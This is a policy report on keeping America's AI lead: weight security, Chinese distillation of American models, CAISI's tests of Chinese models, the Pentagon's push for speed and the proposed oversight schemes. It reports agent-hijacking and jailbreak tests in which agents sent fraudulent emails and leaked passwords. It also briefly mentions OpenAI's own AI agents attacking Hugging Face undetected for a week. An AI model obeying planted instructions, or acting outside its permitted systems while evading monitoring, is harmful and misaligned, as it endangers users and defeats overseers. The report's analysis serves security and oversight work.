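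His result counts more against permanent containment than against protecting a lead. Containment fails if an untrustworthy actor gets a dangerous model, even five years later. Protecting a national lead only requires delaying rivals while the leader keeps advancing. If security makes China wait six months longer for each generation of models, the United States stays six months further ahead, even though every model eventually spreads. Security loses this value if rivals can copy a model before the next American one is ready. Axios argues that Kimi K3 showed how quickly China can close the gap, even if American companies pull ahead again.

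Sytsma also favours enforcement that takes only a little more effort as the number of actors to watch grows. Banning accounts one by one fails that standard, because each ban takes the developer effort and the copyist can open another account. Anthropic now tries to trace networks of accounts to the organisation behind them. It has also changed Claude to show a summary of its reasoning instead of the original, which makes stolen transcripts less useful. That change applies to every customer at once, however many copyists there are.

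### Openness and outside research

A country that publishes its models openly helps itself as well as its rivals. Alvin Graylin told the broadcaster DW that Chinese laboratories get developers around the world to test and improve their models by releasing them openly. Roughly 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face build on Chinese ones, according to the Trivium China Podcast. A country that kept everything secret could protect its lead in the best model but fall behind in getting developers worldwide to build on its models.

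This argument is strongest for models no longer at the frontier and for safety methods such as the Jacobian lens, which an outsider checked and improved within the year. It is weak for an unreleased model, because the leader gains no outside testers or foreign users from weights it keeps secret. A developer can therefore publish much of its work and still guard its newest weights closely. Training methods are harder to judge, because publishing one attracts researchers and lets others find its errors, but a method that saves computing power may help a Chinese company with few chips more than it helps an American company with many.

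Secrecy also hinders outside safety research. Techzine reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer disclose their models' reasoning in full because it is such good training material. Researchers therefore can't use the full text to check whether a model reasons honestly. A researcher who sends thousands of similar questions to look for a dangerous weakness also resembles someone collecting training data. The federal agencies want developers to give suspected copyists worse answers without telling them, but to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators of any such change. SecureWorld doubts that companies can reliably tell copyists, researchers and large corporate customers apart.

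An evaluator who was mistakenly given degraded answers, and didn't know it, would report that a model was less capable, and perhaps less dangerous, than it was. Anthropic made Fable 5's hidden safeguards against copying visible after developers protested, according to Punto Informatico. Registering trusted researchers in advance, or letting them run code on the developer's own computers as NDIF does, would reduce the conflict, but either arrangement would favour established institutions over unknown researchers.

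### How security fails and what would show it

Security usually fails at a point the company neglected while strengthening another. A developer may encrypt its weights well and still let hundreds of employees copy them. It may also suspend its own rules in the rush before a release. An auditor can usefully ask how many people and systems can export a full copy of the weights, how many exceptions managers granted in the past quarter and how long those exceptions stayed open, since written policies don't show any of this.

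How long an intrusion goes undetected also matters, as does who discovers it. A company that overlooks an attack by its own AI agents for a week, as OpenAI did in July, could also overlook a spy. The quarterly test attacks that Nevo proposes would produce better evidence than waiting for a real theft. It would be a bad sign if government hackers kept stealing the weights, or if flaws found in one exercise were still unfixed at the next.

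The number of banned accounts is a poor measure of success against distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes one reselling network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. MiniMax switched to a newly released Claude model within 24 hours, according to the federal advisory. Better measures would be the amount of suspicious traffic a month after a ban and the price of illicit access. Resellers still offer American models for a fraction of the official price, which suggests that the defences have not yet made copying expensive.

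Protection at one company can also push copyists to another. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to extract cyber skills from Fable 5 but gave up when the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu then turned, by Anthropic's account, to an older Claude model and to another American developer's leading model because it considered their safeguards weaker. This is the best published sign that defences can work, though it comes from the company that built them. The least protected leading model therefore limits what the country gains, which gives the companies a reason to share warnings.

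Fable 5 allows a better test of whether copying drives Chinese progress, because its safeguards protect cyber skills more strongly than other skills. If copying does drive progress, the time Chinese models take to match Fable 5 should increase more for hacking than for ordinary programming, compared with the time they took to match earlier American models. If neither delay changes, Chinese developers have either found another source to copy or needed less help than US officials believe.

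## Judge whether testing speeds civilian and military adoption

A developer protects its lead in building AI by stopping rivals from copying its model, but its country also needs people to use the model. Many analysts believe people will hold back until someone has tested it. The best-known version of this argument is in *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a chapter of the National Security Commission on AI's 2021 report to Congress. The commissioners warned that if AI systems routinely fail, or behave unpredictably in ways that do serious damage, leaders and operators will reject them, Congress will stop paying for them and the public will turn against them.

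The commissioners wanted people to have "justified confidence" in AI, a term they took from an engineering standard. Under that standard, people need grounds for confidence before they depend on a system, and stronger grounds the more they depend on it. A soldier who uses AI to translate a menu needs less evidence than one who uses it to translate an intercepted order. The commissioners thought the Pentagon's methods for testing older equipment could not provide this evidence for AI, and that agencies had no common way to measure whether a system was trustworthy. They asked the Pentagon to test AI systems continuously and the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish standards, measures and tools. They also recommended research into interpretability as another source of confidence.

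Their warning is about what happens when systems fail. The conclusion that testing speeds adoption depends on four further steps: testers must find faults, developers must fix them, buyers must learn of the improvement, and buyers must then adopt the system sooner than they otherwise would have. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, the whole chain would succeed only 41% of the time.

Testing can also slow adoption for good reasons. NSCAI noted that people trust machines too much in some situations and too little in others. Test results should lead wary operators to use sound systems more and careless operators to use faulty systems less. A programme that counted only new users would treat the drop in use of faulty systems as a failure.

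### Trust and use in surveys

In late 2024 and early 2025, the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies, and people in emerging economies also used it more. This seems to support the Commission, since higher trust was accompanied by higher use.

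But using AI could have raised trust, because people who find a chatbot helpful tend to trust it more. A third factor, such as a younger population or optimism about technology, could also have raised both trust and use. Testing is an unlikely explanation, because most of the world's AI testing takes place in a few rich countries, where people trust AI less. And in the 17 countries also surveyed in 2022, trust had fallen while use had risen, so people will evidently use a tool they have doubts about if it saves them time.

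Comparisons between firms have the same weakness. A large bank can afford well-tested software, staff training and lawyers, so its size may explain both its testing and its use of AI. Rules don't explain much of the difference between countries. In 2024, 28% of Danish firms with at least ten employees used AI, but only 3% of Romanian ones did, according to Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. Both countries are in the EU's single market and were subject to the same new AI law, most of which did not yet apply.

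Firms' own reasons for not using AI are more informative. Since September 2023, the US Census Bureau has asked a large sample of firms every two weeks whether they use AI. The share that used it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% to about 10% in two years. The bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, which raised the figure sharply, so the two series do not form a single trend. Among firms that neither used AI nor planned to, the most common reason in the early surveys was that it did not apply to their business, and test results would not change that view.

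A realistic trial in their own trade might have shown some of these firms a use for AI that they had missed. The survey also counts firms, and most of them are small and do work that puts no lives at risk. The Commission's argument is more plausible for hospitals, power companies and armed forces, but we can learn almost nothing about them from a national average.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

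CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models are better evidence of whether testing speeds adoption, because the results and many of buyers' later decisions are public. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model did better on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity.

The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In a simulated office, the centre's testers planted malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would read, a technique called agent hijacking. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on leading American models. Some sent fraudulent emails or passed on users' passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests,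 compared with 8% for the American models.

The centre has since tested newer models and refined its method. CAISI (2026) treats models like pupils who sit the same exam. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and chooses the values that best fit the results. The probability that a model solves a task is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

This puts models on one scale even if they did not all take every test. On the published version of the scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 in the spring of 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so the American model's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. The centre judged V4 Pro to be as capable as GPT-5, an American model about eight months older.

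| Chinese model | Date of CAISI's report | Capability | Safeguards and content |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | Behind the best American models on almost every benchmark | Far easier to hijack and jailbreak |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 December 2025 | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 | Agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
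| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | About eight months behind | Not covered |
| GLM-5.2 | 8 July 2026 | Level with an American model from December 2025 | Resisted all public hijacking attacks, but helped to develop cyberattacks |
| Kimi K3 (cyber skills only) | 23 July 2026 | Completed 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on average; the best American models completed 28.5 | Did not refuse to attempt cyberattacks |

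The centre belongs to a government that wants American companies to win, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "American AI dominates" in a statement accompanying its first DeepSeek report. But there are good reasons to take its measurements seriously. It chose its tests for V4 Pro before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model correctly. It also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

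CAISI's estimate of the gap is less certain. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek put its own lag at three to six months. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* questions CAISI's finding of a widening gap, citing an independent index from Artificial Analysis that shows a fairly steady one. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 on three sets of mathematics problems, but scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on CAISI's private programming test, which no developer could have prepared for. Two buyers could reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same report if one needs a model for school mathematics and the other needs one for programming.

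These reports show that testers find faults, but it is harder to confirm the next step, that developers repair them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on that model, a great improvement on DeepSeek's 2025 models. But GLM-5.2 comes from a different company, which may never have read the DeepSeek report. To show that a test led to a repair, CAISI would have to test the same developer's model again after a fix. Repairs to open-weight models also may not last, because anyone who runs such a model on their own computers can remove its safeguards.

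### Whether buyers and governments acted on the results

CAISI's first DeepSeek report did not turn buyers away in large numbers, and American companies kept switching to Chinese models after it. In August 2026, 60% of American requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese (Uren 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). OpenRouter's customers are not typical of American business, and its figures leave out companies that run the models on their own computers. The figures also can't show how fast use would have grown if CAISI had published nothing.

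In November 2026, after a seven-month inquiry into why companies choose these models, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) reported that cost, customisation and performance close to the frontier were driving adoption. The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Uren reports that all three said they chose models for performance, cost, response speed and flexibility. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and Anysphere built its own programming model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

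These companies addressed security by limiting what a model could do. DoorDash told the committees that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, checks that nobody has altered the model files, and uses several overlapping safeguards. The Commission had recommended this kind of design in 2021, with components that check each other and contain failures. A company that already assumes its model will sometimes misbehave has less need for a government test to establish this. The inquiry did not establish that the three companies' use of Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak of sensitive data, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

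Price also matters, and published comparisons are easy to misread. The most expensive American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. But when CAISI compared the full cost of solving the same tasks with China's V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. A programming firm that read this comparison might stay with an American supplier. So cost tests could help American sales more than security tests, at least among companies that have already built their own safeguards.

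Cursor told the committees that it would look into phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. That concern is about governments rather than test scores. Cursor also has a commercial reason to switch, since SpaceX, which bought it in August, develops the rival Grok models.

The clearest government action is an order, made public in October 2026, that bars DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies. CAISI's first report, released a year earlier, may have contributed to it. But officials had worried about DeepSeek's ties to the Chinese state before CAISI tested it, and the order applies only to DeepSeek, although CAISI had also found weak safeguards in models from Moonshot and Zhipu. The House committees want to extend the ban to all Chinese models in federal systems, but Congress has not enacted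 their proposals.

At other times, officials chose speed over reducing risk. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* describes three measures that the Trump administration considered and dropped: licence requirements for using several Chinese companies' software, an advisory discouraging the use of Chinese models, and an order making American hosts guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches. Officials who feared that such measures would stifle innovation won the argument.

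An older case shows that a warning alone can have little effect on buyers. In 2012, the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to spend billions of dollars to remove it. The buyers knew about the risk, but most of the harm would have fallen on the country. Test results are most likely to change a decision when a failure would hurt the buyer.

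A test can also help sell a rival's product. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, a guide for companies, quotes the centre's view that GLM-5.2 was "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" when it came out. A purchasing manager could cite that sentence to justify choosing GLM-5.2. The American test would then speed up the firm's adoption of AI, but a Chinese company would gain the user.

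The centre's reports reach buyers sooner than they used to. Its report on Kimi K2 Thinking came out 36 days after the model, and its report on GLM-5.2 took 22 days. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the centre produced with Britain's AI Security Institute, took seven. Moonshot had promised to publish the weights by a later date, so companies could read the assessment before they could download the model. However, the assessment covered only cyber skills and relied on few tests. CNAS (2026) wants the Commerce Department to publish national security risk assessments of advanced Chinese systems within 72 hours of their release, which would probably require testers to cover even less.

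For foreign customers, a model is also less reliable if its developer's government might cut off access. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its two newest models, and foreign customers did not regain the first of them until 1 July. A foreign bank that depended on one of these models would have lost access however well the model had performed in tests. A Chinese model that the bank had downloaded could not be withdrawn this way, and American testing can't offset that advantage.

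### The Pentagon's case for speed

The Department of War (2026) rejects the Commission's view that confidence comes before use. In an AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than using AI with "imperfect alignment". He wants suppliers to be able to deliver their newest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. He lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that slow the use of AI, along with contracting and hiring. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that is not set by law.

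The memorandum makes a serious argument that armed forces can learn by using AI in the field. Hegseth wants to give operators AI, collect their feedback within days and update the software faster than an enemy can adapt. Operators find faults that laboratory testers would not think to look for, and by the time a year-long test ends, the developer has already replaced the model. Field use becomes a form of testing, which the Commission also wanted when it asked for continuous tests with real users.

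How well this works depends on how much harm a mistake can do. The memorandum covers both GenAI.mil, which offers commercial models to three million military and civilian staff, and agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A clerk who receives a bad summary can correct it and report the fault the same day, but reporting a fault can't undo a strike on a wrongly identified target. Some dangerous faults appear only when an enemy tries to exploit them, so months of trouble-free exercises may not reveal them.

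The memorandum also shows that leaders can order people to use a system even when nobody has justified confidence in it, which is an exception to the Commission's argument, at least for the military's senior leaders. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, thinks it has historically used too little AI. His complaint is consistent with both sides of the dispute, because slow paperwork and well-founded distrust would both have kept use low.

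The Pentagon can direct spending on AI more easily than it can make operators rely on it. A staff officer can open the required tool every morning and then do the work by hand. Hegseth orders metrics on deployment speed, usage and effect on the mission, and intends to base future funding mainly on usage and effect. He does not order counts of errors, incidents or cases where an operator overruled the system. From usage alone, the Pentagon can't tell whether a unit trusts a good system or trusts a bad one too much.

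The 30-day target leaves time for some testing. The centre's 22-day assessment of GLM-5.2 would fit within it, and testers could start earlier if a developer gave them access before release. They would have less time to find out how the model performs with a particular unit's data, on its networks and against a determined enemy. The Commission wanted agencies to retest a system whenever they use it for something new, which would take more of the testers' time.

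An Army battlefield network project shows how testing and speed can work together. In October 2025, Reuters reported that an Army technology official had called a prototype of the network, from Anduril and Palantir, "very high risk" and warned that the Army could not control which users saw which data or verify that the software was secure. The Army said that it had since dealt with the weaknesses, and it continued the project. The prototype was a data network that can support AI tools, not an AI model. If the Army's account is right, a reviewer found faults and the developers fixed them within weeks. But nobody has shown that soldiers received the network any sooner as a result.

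### Fewer testers for more systems

The Pentagon had reduced its capacity for independent tests before it adopted the strategy. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 to advise the defence secretary on whether weapons work under realistic conditions. On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that a review had found redundant and non-essential work there that hindered rapid deployment of the best systems.

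Hegseth limited the Pentagon's testing office to 46 staff, down from 94, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He also ordered it to end its contractors' support within seven days unless its leaders requested a review, The Washington Times (2025) reported. He expected to save more than $300 million a year, according to MeriTalk's *DoD downsizing operational test and evaluation office*.

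A year later, Congress' auditors at GAO reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the office's authorised civilian posts had fallen from 89 to 30 in a month and recovered to 45 by January 2026. Its cyber assessment team lost five of its ten posts and then regained four. The office oversaw 265 weapons programmes in 2024 and 173 in 2025, a cut of 35%. The auditors mention several factors behind that reduction, so the staff cuts may explain only part of it.

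Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected in October 2025 that the Pentagon had not assessed the effects of the cuts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). The objection is fair, but if the Pentagon hasn't assessed the effects, Congress doesn't know them either. The auditors' staffing figures don't show whether any system reached troops sooner or failed more often, and they cover weapons in general, only some of which use AI.

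The auditors do identify a gap that matters for AI, asking whether Congress needs to explicitly require the office to oversee fast-track and classified programmes. If the law doesn't require a test, the Barrier Removal Board may be able to waive it. An AI tool bought through a classified fast-track programme could therefore reach a battlefield without an independent test, even though the law still required one for a new tank.

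### Aircraft and medicines

Matheny, whose testimony to Congress appeared earlier, said that government standards led consumers to trust early American aircraft and medicines. But the two industries had different experiences, and both help in judging AI.

In the early 1920s, anyone in the United States could build an aeroplane and sell rides in it. Frequent crashes frightened passengers and investors, and much of the industry asked Congress for federal rules. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 introduced licences for pilots and certificates for aircraft. American airlines carried fewer than 6,000 passengers that year and about 173,000 in 1929.

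Certification does not explain all of this growth. The Post Office had begun to pay private airlines to carry mail, Charles Lindbergh's 1927 flight across the Atlantic made flying popular, and manufacturers introduced larger planes. But the industry's request for rules is some evidence that certification helped, because the companies had money at stake. They expected certificates to help them because passengers could not inspect an engine themselves and one company's crash hurt every company's sales.

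A certificate is useful only to the extent that the certifier is independent. US regulators left much of the checking of Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing's own staff. After two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Chinese authorities grounded the plane before US authorities did. US airlines could not fly passengers in it again for 20 months, much longer than a thorough test of the faulty control software would have taken.

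The evidence that testing causes delay is much stronger for medicines. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. The United States largely avoided this because an American reviewer had refused to approve the drug without better evidence. In 1962, Congress began to require proof that a new medicine was effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half since the change. New drugs also became rarer in Britain, so some of the decline had other causes, but the decline was steeper in the United States.

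Testing became faster when the testers had more staff. In 1992, Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration to charge companies fees, which it used to hire reviewers, and its typical review time fell by about half over the decade. Congress also gave the agency deadlines, but the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline went on to have more safety problems than drugs approved at other times.

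The aviation case supports testing AI where buyers can't judge a product themselves and one company's accident would frighten every company's customers. Systems for hospitals and power grids fit that description better than office chatbots do. The medicines case suggests that the number of testers affects the delay as much as the rules do. An agency that requires tests and then cuts its testing staff may delay products without providing the assurance that testing is meant to give. Carpenter's finding also counts against rigid testing deadlines of 72 hours or 30 days, unless testers can report that they haven't finished.

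Neither comparison fits AI exactly. An aircraft type stays much the same for years after certification, and a pill doesn't change at all. An AI developer may update a model every few weeks, and a customer who downloads one can retrain it. People can also use the same model to write poems and to plan air strikes. A general certificate for a model would therefore cover versions and uses that were never tested. A certificate for one version in one use, with a new test after major changes, would be closer to the certification that made passengers willing to fly.

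### What a testing programme should record

A testing centre usually records how many models it tested and what faults it found. To measure its effect on adoption, it would also have to track what buyers do afterwards. The records below would show at what stage tested models fail to reach use.

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Date on which an agency or company first considered the system, and dates of the test | How much waiting the test added |
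| Each serious fault, the date of its repair and the result of a second test | Whether testing leads to repairs |
| Who received the report, and whether they read it before deciding | Whether buyers learn the results |
| The buyer's planned decision before seeing the report, the final decision and the reason | Whether the report changed the decision |
| Use after six and twelve months, with errors, incidents and cases of staff overruling the system | Whether the buyer's confidence was justified |

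The buyer's planned decision is the most valuable of these records and one of the easiest to collect. An official would write down "approve", "reject" or "wait" before opening the test report. If officials almost never changed their plans after reading the reports, testing hardly affected adoption, however good the tests were. Rejections need follow-up too. If an agency rejects a system because of a test and another agency uses it without trouble for a year, the test may have deprived the first agency of a useful tool.

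Even good records would not show what would have happened without the test. The Pentagon could get some evidence by comparing delays and later faults in the 92 programmes removed from its test office's list with those in programmes that stayed. But officials probably removed the programmes that worried them least, so the comparison would make independent testing look unnecessary.

A fairer comparison would be possible when more systems need tests than the centre's staff can handle. The centre could draw lots to decide which systems to test first, and leave agencies to judge the others by their usual procedures. The draw would exclude systems that could kill someone or that the law requires agencies to test. The centre would then compare how long the systems in each group took to enter regular use, and how many in each were still working well a year later.

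Such a trial needs many systems. Suppose approval times typically differ from the average by about 90 days. With 40 systems in each group, the centre would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 56 days. To detect 28 days, it would need 160 in each group. No single agency is likely to buy that many similar systems in a year, so several would have to pool their records and define faults, approvals and regular use in the same way.

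## Choose how government and companies share testing and security work

Even if agencies pooled their records, they would still depend on developers for access to the models. No federal law requires American developers to let the government test a model before release. The White House has relied on two voluntary arrangements, and two members of Congress want to make review mandatory. The table lists the two arrangements and the proposal from loosest to strictest, as they stood at the start of December 2026.

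| Arrangement | Status | Who checks | Wait it can cause | If the checker finds a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Signed by six companies on 29 September | The company, and an auditor it hires | None set | The company decides what to do |
| Executive order of 2 June | In force | The NSA and other agencies, if the developer agrees | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | The developer decides what to do |
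| American AI Security Act | Before two House committees | The NSA | 30 days, or 60 with an extension | The developer must generally follow the NSA's recommendations |

### Self-policing under the accord

Executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump ("super intelligence" is his administration's new name for AI). According to law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the companies promised four layers of checks. They will monitor their models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for attempts to get into other systems. An internal team will make sure this monitoring works, an independent outside auditor will also assess it, and an independent board committee will oversee both.

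None of these checks delays a release. An auditor can examine a company's monitoring while its engineers train the next model, so the accord should barely reduce the American lead.

Four layers may add less safety than they appear to, because the later ones depend on the first. If the monitoring, the internal team and the auditor each missed a serious fault 30% of the time, and their misses were unrelated, all three would miss the same fault in less than 3% of cases. But the team and the auditor work largely from records that the monitoring produces. If it never recorded an agent's outgoing traffic, they would probably miss what the agent did too, and the chance of all three missing the fault would stay near 30%. An auditor reading OpenAI's logs in July might have traced the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI's agents no faster than the company did.

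The company also chooses and pays its auditor. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) points out that AI companies can limit what outside evaluators see and can do without their evaluations. Crowell & Moring note that California passed laws in October to set up a process for validating AI auditors. That could keep out incompetent auditors, but it would not stop a company from dropping a strict one.

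The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October, is responsible for following up the accord. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They have 120 days, until February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The Force began by telling laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

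Officials met the AI accord's signatories on 3 December, and the White House announced the resulting timetable, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "will aim" to have held a first board committee meeting on compliance.

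The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the standards they are supposed to apply are in place. Each company's standards are also internal, so a company with lax standards could pass its audit more easily than one with strict standards. The Force could fix this with little effort by asking every auditor for the same few facts, such as how often a model reached a system outside its permitted network and how long the staff took to notice.

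In *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, Daws (2026) reports that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security, which would be a stricter form of self-policing. American stockbrokers have one, FINRA, which writes rules and fines members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton used to chair. FINRA can enforce its rules because a firm generally can't sell shares to the public without being a member. Without a comparable penalty, an AI organisation could only embarrass members that ignored its rules.

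### Voluntary access under the June order

The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber skills. The head of the NSA then decides how skilled a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

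The window comes before a limited release, and public sale follows later. Anthropic had already released its Mythos model this way to a small group that included technology companies and banks. On the day Trump signed the order, the company said it had added another 150 organisations, according to Fortune (2026). Trusted partners use such a model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems, so a full 30-day wait could delay defenders most. The wait adds no delay if the developer would have spent that month on its own tests anyway.

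The main dispute was over the length of the window. An earlier draft in May allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. A 90-day review could have used up as much as 45% of a six-and-a-half-month lead, compared with up to 15% for a 30-day review.

In section 3(c), Trump explicitly barred agencies from using the framework to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. A developer can therefore refuse access without breaking any rule, or release its model the day after receiving a bad report. This is the arrangement's main weakness, because the least careful developers are the most likely to decline to take part.

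Refusing may be harder than the order's text suggests. TechTarget warns that participation may be an unofficial requirement for companies with government contracts. The government also has powers outside the order, such as the one it used later in June to cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. A developer aware of such powers may participate to stay on good terms with officials. Officials would then gain influence without the published criteria and rights of appeal that a licensing law would normally include.

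The order gave agencies until 2 July to begin strengthening government networks, and until 1 August to complete the classified tests and design the framework. It does not require them to publish the threshold, the number of models reviewed or the length of each review, so it gives outsiders no way to judge whether the framework has delayed a release or led to a repair. A congressional committee could request those figures in a closed session without learning how the tests work.

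The order also set up a clearinghouse under the Treasury, where agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate the search for flaws in software. AI models can now find such flaws faster than programmers can fix them. If three companies each reported 100 flaws in the same banking software, with 60 flaws on all three lists and the rest on only one, the programmers would receive 300 reports about 180 flaws, in no useful order. A clearinghouse can remove the duplicates, confirm that each flaw is real and send programmers the most dangerous ones first.

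Coordination speeds up repairs without delaying any model, which is a strong argument for it. But the clearinghouse would hold a list of unrepaired weaknesses in banks, hospitals and power companies, and a spy who copied it could use it at once. Deleting each entry after the repair and keeping each industry's list on a separate system would limit the damage.

The order is also narrow because its threshold for review depends on cyber skills alone. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would not qualify. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) describes the administration's policy as focused on cybersecurity and national security, with less attention to AI safety in general.

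### Mandatory review

On 10 November 2026, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act in the House. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before first release and again after substantial modifications. Developers would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. Reviewers would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

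The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy.

Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government. A compulsory review would also cover developers that a voluntary one misses. It would treat American companies equally, so none would lose customers to a less careful domestic competitor. But it would not apply to a Chinese developer's releases in China, so any time it took would shorten the country's lead.

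A 60-day review would use up 30% of a lead of six and a half months if no other preparations took place during it. The total delay could depend even more on what counts as a "substantial modification". If a developer improved a model every six weeks and each improvement needed a 30-day review, the NSA would be reviewing some version of the model five days out of every seven. Developers might then save up improvements for fewer, larger releases, and customers would wait longer for the security fixes included in them. Regulators could prevent that wait by exempting changes that only fix a fault.

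The rule about missed deadlines protects developers from an agency that never decides, but it makes the review only as good as its staffing. The average number of models under review equals the number that arrive each day multiplied by the days each review takes. If companies submitted 24 models a year, a number assumed here for illustration, and each review took 30 days, the average would be

24/365 × 30 ≈ 2

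If every review took 60 days, it would be four. Submissions also arrive in clusters, because companies often respond to a competitor's release with their own. Even if submissions arrived at random, an agency with three review teams would have more than three models waiting or under review on about one day in seven. A model that arrived on such a day could be released before its review was finished.

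An overworked agency would also be tempted to request the extension every time, or to rush its reviews to finish just before the deadline, as drug reviewers seem to have done. Congress could reduce both risks by allowing release only to trusted partners when the NSA is late, until the review is finished.

The bill has little time because it will lapse if it has not passed by 3 January 2027. Republicans lose control of both chambers that day, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026), so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a Congress led by Democrats. Trump, who had ruled out licensing under his own order in June, could veto it.

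### What laboratories may agree among themselves

Developers can also coordinate without the government. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. Members of this non-profit share information about weaknesses and threats and write up good practice. Because they are competitors, they must take care to comply with antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict competition.

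Telling a competitor about a new jailbreak carries little legal risk. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. An agreement to hold back a dangerous model for three months is much riskier, because competition might have brought customers the product sooner. Good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The court held that a group can't justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

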